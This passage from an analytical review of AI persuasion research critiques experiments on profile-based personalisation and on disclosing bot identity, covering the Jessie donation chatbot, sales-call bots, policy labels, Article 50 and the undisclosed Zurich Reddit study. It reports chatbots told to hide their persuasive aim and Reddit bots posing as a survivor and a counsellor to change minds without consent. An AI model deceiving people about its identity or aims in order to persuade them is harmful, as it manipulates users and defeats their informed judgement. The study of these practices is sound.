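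Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true gain were 3 points, an experiment with 150 people per arm would get a significant result about 8% of the time, and only if its estimate was at least 11 points. This is a reason to expect a repeat of the stock experiment to find a smaller effect. The original compared two groups of 120 people and had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 18 points in the share who changed their ranking. It found a gain of 24 points, with a rough interval from 12 to 36.

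These numbers are only a guide for the other studies. Measuring attitudes before and after a conversation, or testing each person in every condition, removes some of the variation between people. Wei and colleagues did both, which helps to explain how they got significant results from 24 people, but such a small group can easily be unrepresentative. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had nearly 77,000 participants. Judging from its published interval, it could reliably detect an average gain of about 0.3 points on its 100-point scale.

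The experiment by Timm and colleagues had only 33 participants, too few to settle much. Each participant took part in four debates with GPT-4o mini and read two fixed arguments, on different topics. In the simple debate, GPT-4o mini received the person's opinion but no profile of them.

| Condition | Moved towards the persuader's side | Average shift, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 42.7% | 0.78 |
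| Debate with made-up statistics | 43.5% | 0.82 |
| Debate with a profile | 34.0% | 0.48 |
| Debate with both | 51.0% | 1.15 |
| Human-written argument | 32.1% | 0.83 |
| AI-written argument | 45.9% | 0.72 |

The margin of error on each percentage is about 17 points, so the profile could have helped or hurt. Detecting a real drop from 42.7% to 34.0% would take nearly 500 people per arm if each person took part in only one debate. Timm and colleagues noticed that with a profile, GPT-4o mini used much of its reply to sympathise with people and restate their views. This left less room for facts, which would explain a loss if there was one.

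Noels and colleagues infer from the fourth row that personalisation works best when it guides another technique, such as choosing which statistics to use. But adding the profile to the statistics raised the success rate by only 7.5 points, well within the margin of error. The combined version also had three copies of the model discuss each reply in private before giving it. That extra planning might have helped even without personal details.

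### Which personalisation, and by how much

Noels and colleagues argue that researchers should ask which form of personalisation works best and how much it adds, rather than whether it works at all, because a persuader with a profile can do everything that one without a profile can, and more. They suspect that the negative results arise because researchers don't yet know how to personalise well.

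It is better to ask how much a profile helps than whether it helps, because an experiment could have missed a useful gain or exaggerated a tiny one. But the reasoning behind this question only shows that an ideal persuader would lose nothing by having a profile. The gain could still be close to zero, as it is when one argument is the best for nearly everyone. An ideal persuader would also ignore a bad profile, but real persuaders don't, as the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts show.

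There is some evidence that the form of personalisation matters. Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 match its tone to the listener's personality in half of the conversations. Matching tone had no reliable effect on rankings, but linking arguments to people's lives and values did. The survey describes a study by Meguellati and colleagues in which tailoring advertisements to openness improved people's attitudes and intention to buy, but tailoring to neuroticism did not. However, when Lin and colleagues removed personalisation from AI conversations about the Polish presidential election, broad arguments worked just as well.

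If researchers tested 20 useless forms of personalisation in search of the best one, at least one would probably look effective by chance at p < 0.05. And if they attribute every failure to choosing the wrong form, no experiment can count against personalisation.

A better approach would be to estimate how much tailoring could add before looking for the best way to tailor. Researchers could randomly assign many people to different arguments and use half of the results to learn which argument suits which profile. They could then test those choices on the other half against the single best argument. The difference would give an upper limit on how much that profile could add with those arguments, however well a model used it. Tappin and colleagues did something close to this with political advertisements, but none of the experiments in the table did it with conversations.

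## What happens when listeners know the persuader is a bot

Someone who learns that a friendly stranger is a program may stop listening, or may resent personal questions that would seem kind from a human. A system that tries to get to know its listener could therefore lose more by disclosing that it is a bot than one that gives everyone the same argument. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, beginning with a donation chatbot called Jessie.

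### A donation chatbot called Jessie

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot called Jessie from the PersuasionForGood dialogues and had it ask 790 people on Mechanical Turk to donate to Save the Children. The pay and the private donation step at the end were the same as in the original PersuasionForGood task.

The researchers varied two things at random. Every message began with either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", so people saw the label at least ten times. The chatbot also opened with two personal questions, two non-personal ones, all four, or none. The non-personal questions were whether the person had heard of Save the Children and whether they had donated to a charity before. The personal ones were whether they knew about the dangers children face in conflict areas and whether they had kids. (This division is debatable. Past giving seems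 more personal than awareness of war, and Wang and colleagues had classed it as personal.)

Overall, 45% of people donated, compared with 54% in the original conversations between humans. The two studies recruited participants separately and Jessie was a clumsy conversationalist, so the gap doesn't show that people dislike giving to bots. Asking questions didn't increase donations on average. They were slightly higher when Jessie asked none, but the difference wasn't significant.

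### The label and what people believed

The label had almost no effect on whether people thought they were talking to a human or a bot. Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% said afterwards that their partner was human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Jessie's messages may have contributed to the confusion, because most came from human persuaders. One sample dialogue includes a line about what Jessie would do if it were raising its kids in Syria.

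Since the label didn't change people's beliefs, randomising it can't show how those beliefs affect donations. Shi and colleagues therefore compared people by what they believed. Those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, with a coefficient of 0.44, or about 1.55 times the odds. Given the overall rate of 45%, this means roughly 52% of them donated, compared with 41% of those who thought it was a bot. They conclude that the perceived identity affects donations and the displayed one doesn't.

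But the researchers did not randomly assign participants' beliefs about whether Jessie was a bot, and they asked about those beliefs only after the conversation, so the decision to donate may have affected the belief. When someone agreed to give, Jessie asked for a little more, confirmed the amount and said goodbye. When someone refused, it worked through its remaining appeals, so people who said no saw more of the script. One participant took Jessie for a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Jessie also misread about one message in six, and a confused reply could both discourage a donation and reveal that Jessie was a bot.

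The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the people who believed the label they saw. In this group, the "Jessie (bot)" label did predict lower donations, with a coefficient of −0.52. They take this as evidence that disclosure lowers donations, but dropping the doubters undoes the randomisation, because it keeps only the third of the "Jessie" group who thought their partner was human and the two-thirds of the "Jessie (bot)" group who thought theirs was a bot.

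Suppose the label affects nobody. A third of people assume any partner is human, and 52% of this group donate. The rest assume any partner is a bot, and 41% of them donate.

| Label | Donations from people who think it's human | Donations from people who think it's a bot |
|---|---|---|
| "Jessie" | 52% | 41% |
| "Jessie (bot)" | 52% | 41% |

Keeping only people who believed their label leaves the top-left cell (52%) and the bottom-right cell (41%). The label appears to reduce donations by 11 percentage points, although it has no effect. That gap corresponds to a coefficient of −0.44, so selection alone could explain most of the published −0.52.

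People who saw "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. The researchers attribute this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about things that seem almost human. People may also dislike being misled. Either way, a bot that discloses it is a bot might lose fewer donations than one that people find out, but the paper's main text doesn't separately test this among people who thought Jessie was a bot.

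People who saw the label "Jessie (bot)" rated the conversation as more natural, perhaps because they expected less of a bot. This comparison includes everyone, so it doesn't have the same selection problem. But this was the only significant difference among seven ratings of the chatbot and the conversation, so it could be chance.

### Personal questions without a listener model

Personal questions seemed to help mainly with people who thought Jessie was human. The interaction coefficient was 1.02, so the effect of personal questions on the odds of donating was about 2.8 times as large for these people as for those who thought Jessie was a bot. Shi and colleagues infer that people don't like personal questions from a bot.

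This is plausible, but the questions may also have affected whether participants thought Jessie was human. One participant decided that Jessie was a person because it had asked whether they were a parent and seemed interested in their life. If warm, talkative people were the most likely to draw that conclusion from the questions, and also the most likely to give, the same interaction would appear even if nobody minded a bot's questions.

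Jessie made little use of people's answers to its personal questions. It could answer factual questions, and it chose the wording of an appeal partly by similarity to the person's last message. But it presented its appeals in a fixed order: the charity's credibility, emotion, logic, its own supposed donation, a request for a small sum and a personal story. A parent of two and someone without children would get the same appeals in the same order. The experiment therefore tested the effect of being asked personal questions, not the effect of a persuader that models its listener.

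The researchers justified the fixed order by saying that Wang and colleagues had found no significant interaction between appeals and personalisation. But that earlier paper, which several of the researchers had worked on, highlighted an interaction between emotional appeals and extraversion.

People who thought Jessie was human were also more likely to donate a different amount than they had promised. The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to appear generous to another person but not to a machine. If so, passing for human may increase what people promise a bot more than what they donate. This result comes only from people who believed the label they were given, so it has the same selection problem.

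### AI labels on sales calls and policy messages

Disclosure did far more damage in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment in which chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't say they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed that they were bots before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced workers.

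Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later in the call, but late disclosure also gives customers less chance to decide whether to talk to a machine.

In *Chatbots can help improve sales* (Fox School, Temple University, 2020), Luo, one of the researchers, goes further, saying that sales can fall by nearly 80% if customers merely realise they are talking to a bot. The experiment didn't test this, because it randomised only whether customers were told. As with Jessie, customers who work it out for themselves may differ from the rest or have had a worse conversation.

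Labels on written arguments have had much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

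The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96), and support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Neither difference was significant. Unlike Jessie's label, the AI label worked as intended, since about 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

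When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe their label (74 from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group), that gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063). The full comparison is more trustworthy, because sceptical people may tend both to doubt that a human wrote the message and to resist its argument. Excluding them would then widen the gap even if the label had no effect.

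Few people had firm opinions on the policies, and GPT-4o relied on evidence and expert endorsements. Gallegos and colleagues note that an AI label might do more to weaken a personal story or a message tailored to a small group. A bot can't credibly tell a story about its own children, but it can cite a statistic about drug prices as accurately as a person can.

### Conspiracy theories and a supposedly human partner

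Two experiments on conspiracy theories reached opposite conclusions. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, GPT-4o argued against a belief the participant had described. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

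The researchers never said the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group described their partner as human and 21% suspected it was an AI, while the rest didn't write enough to tell. So the label may have been a weak test of how people respond when they believe the persuader is human. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed the dropouts hadn't changed their minds.

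In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by about 13 points when participants believed they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI, reasoning that losing an argument to a machine would be less embarrassing.

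However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human from the human-label group, leaving about 180. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would cut the group's average fall to about 8.8 points and the human label's lead from 5.9 points to 1.7. If they had responded like the AI-label group, the lead would be about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues checked that the excluded people were similar in age, education and initial beliefs to those who remained, but acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible.

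The supposed human was also a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and people may be more patient with a trainee than with a human campaigner. The topic could matter too, since people in the other experiment could choose any conspiracy theory, while here they discussed a current health issue. We can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### Disclosing what the bot is for

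Disclosure laws have so far focused on telling people that they are dealing with a bot. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that California's bot law had required chatbots in commercial use to identify themselves since July 2019. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, it requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't prescribe a particular label.

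Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how much such a label protects people. In the week before Article 50 began to apply, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot used facts and evidence to argue for the policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different disclosures about it on the survey page.

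| What people were told | Average change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, what it would argue for, and its instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's initial opinions and the policy, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, and the experiment could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. The label gave people little new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

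This may explain part of the difference between the experiments. A label can change people's responses only if they didn't already know they were dealing with a bot. The customers on the sales calls had presumably thought they were talking to a person, whereas people can now tell that a long, polished reply in a chat window came from a bot. A rule like Article 50 could therefore matter more for phone calls and social media accounts than for chat windows.

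Disclosing the bot's purpose and instructions reduced its effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, although they weren't significantly angrier. They also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

But the disclosure quoted the instruction to hide the persuasive goal, and people may have objected more to the concealment than to the goal. Costello and colleagues' follow-up work on conspiracy theories suggests this, since GPT-4 still changed minds when participants knew it was meant to. A campaign that was open about its goal might lose less than half of its effect. Testing this would require another group that learned the bot's goal but not the instruction to hide it.

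Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required participants to complete two rounds of conversation, so nobody could respond to the disclosure by refusing to talk. In a real campaign, some people would probably leave, and the disclosure would then reduce persuasion by more than this experiment shows.

Warning people about a chatbot's flaws doesn't always reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants on a chatbot that agreed with people too readily. A plain AI label didn't change how they saw it. Warnings about its sycophancy made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. People may resist more when someone is trying to change their mind than when a chatbot tells them they are right. In line with this, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces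 persuasive abilities* reports that a model loses influence when people think it has a political bias.

### Disclosing the profile

None of these disclosures told people that the persuader had information about them. Under the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, people who see an advertisement targeted with personal data must be told the main criteria and logic used to select them, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's summary. The regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots.

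Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a warning of this kind on political advertisements. Participants, who scored either high or low on openness, rated ten advertisements that matched their personality and five that didn't. A warning covered five of the matching advertisements until the participant closed it. In the later studies, the warning said that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

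| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads, on a 5-point scale | Reduction with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and the researchers consider all three too small to matter. But their threshold for a negligible effect was 0.126 points, which is more than half of the matching advantage in every study and 85% of it in study 2a, so a warning could have removed most of the benefit of targeting and still counted as negligible. Roughly combining the three estimates gives a reduction of about 0.04 points, or around a quarter of the advantage.

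Carrella and colleagues suggest that people could also have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had agreed to take, which is less disturbing than learning that a stranger has inferred them.

These were single advertisements, and participants rated how persuasive they seemed. Wei and colleagues ran the closest test in conversation, and their chatbot lost most of its advantage in ratings once people knew about the signals it received. But everyone learned this halfway through, so the change may have come from people getting used to the chatbot.

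No experiment seems to have told people that a bot has a profile of their age, politics or values and measured whether the profile still helps. This would take four groups, varying whether the bot has a profile and whether people are truthfully told what it knows about them. If disclosure reduced persuasion only when the bot had a profile, profiles would help less when bots disclose them than most published experiments suggest. A profile could even make a bot less persuasive, since a bot without one has nothing of the kind to disclose.

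### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished summary, describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers used a bot to try to persuade people without telling them that it was a bot or that it had a profile of them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView, where a "delta" marks a changed mind.

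The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every case, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament.

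More than half of the posts later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones. If the 478 posts were spread evenly over the three groups, the confidence interval for that difference is about −7 to +10 points, so the experiment shows very little about the value of the profile. The generic replies could also draw on the post itself. A post on ChangeMyView sets out the person's opinion and reasons, which may be more useful to a persuader than a guess at their age.

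The much larger gap between the bots and ordinary users has other possible explanations. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human commenters, and most users don't write 16 drafts and choose the best. The bots also lied about who they were, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A poster persuaded by a supposed survivor may be responding to the claimed experience as much as to the argument, and a disclosed bot couldn't make that appeal.

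None of the posters had consented to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator received a warning. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the forum's moderators complained that the team had started personalising without a further ethical review. The team replied that it had used only broad demographic attributes. It then abandoned the study, so these figures never went through peer review.

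The researchers write that no forum user raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments. Posters therefore had no reason to discount the comments as a bot's and could not object to a program reading their last 100 posts.
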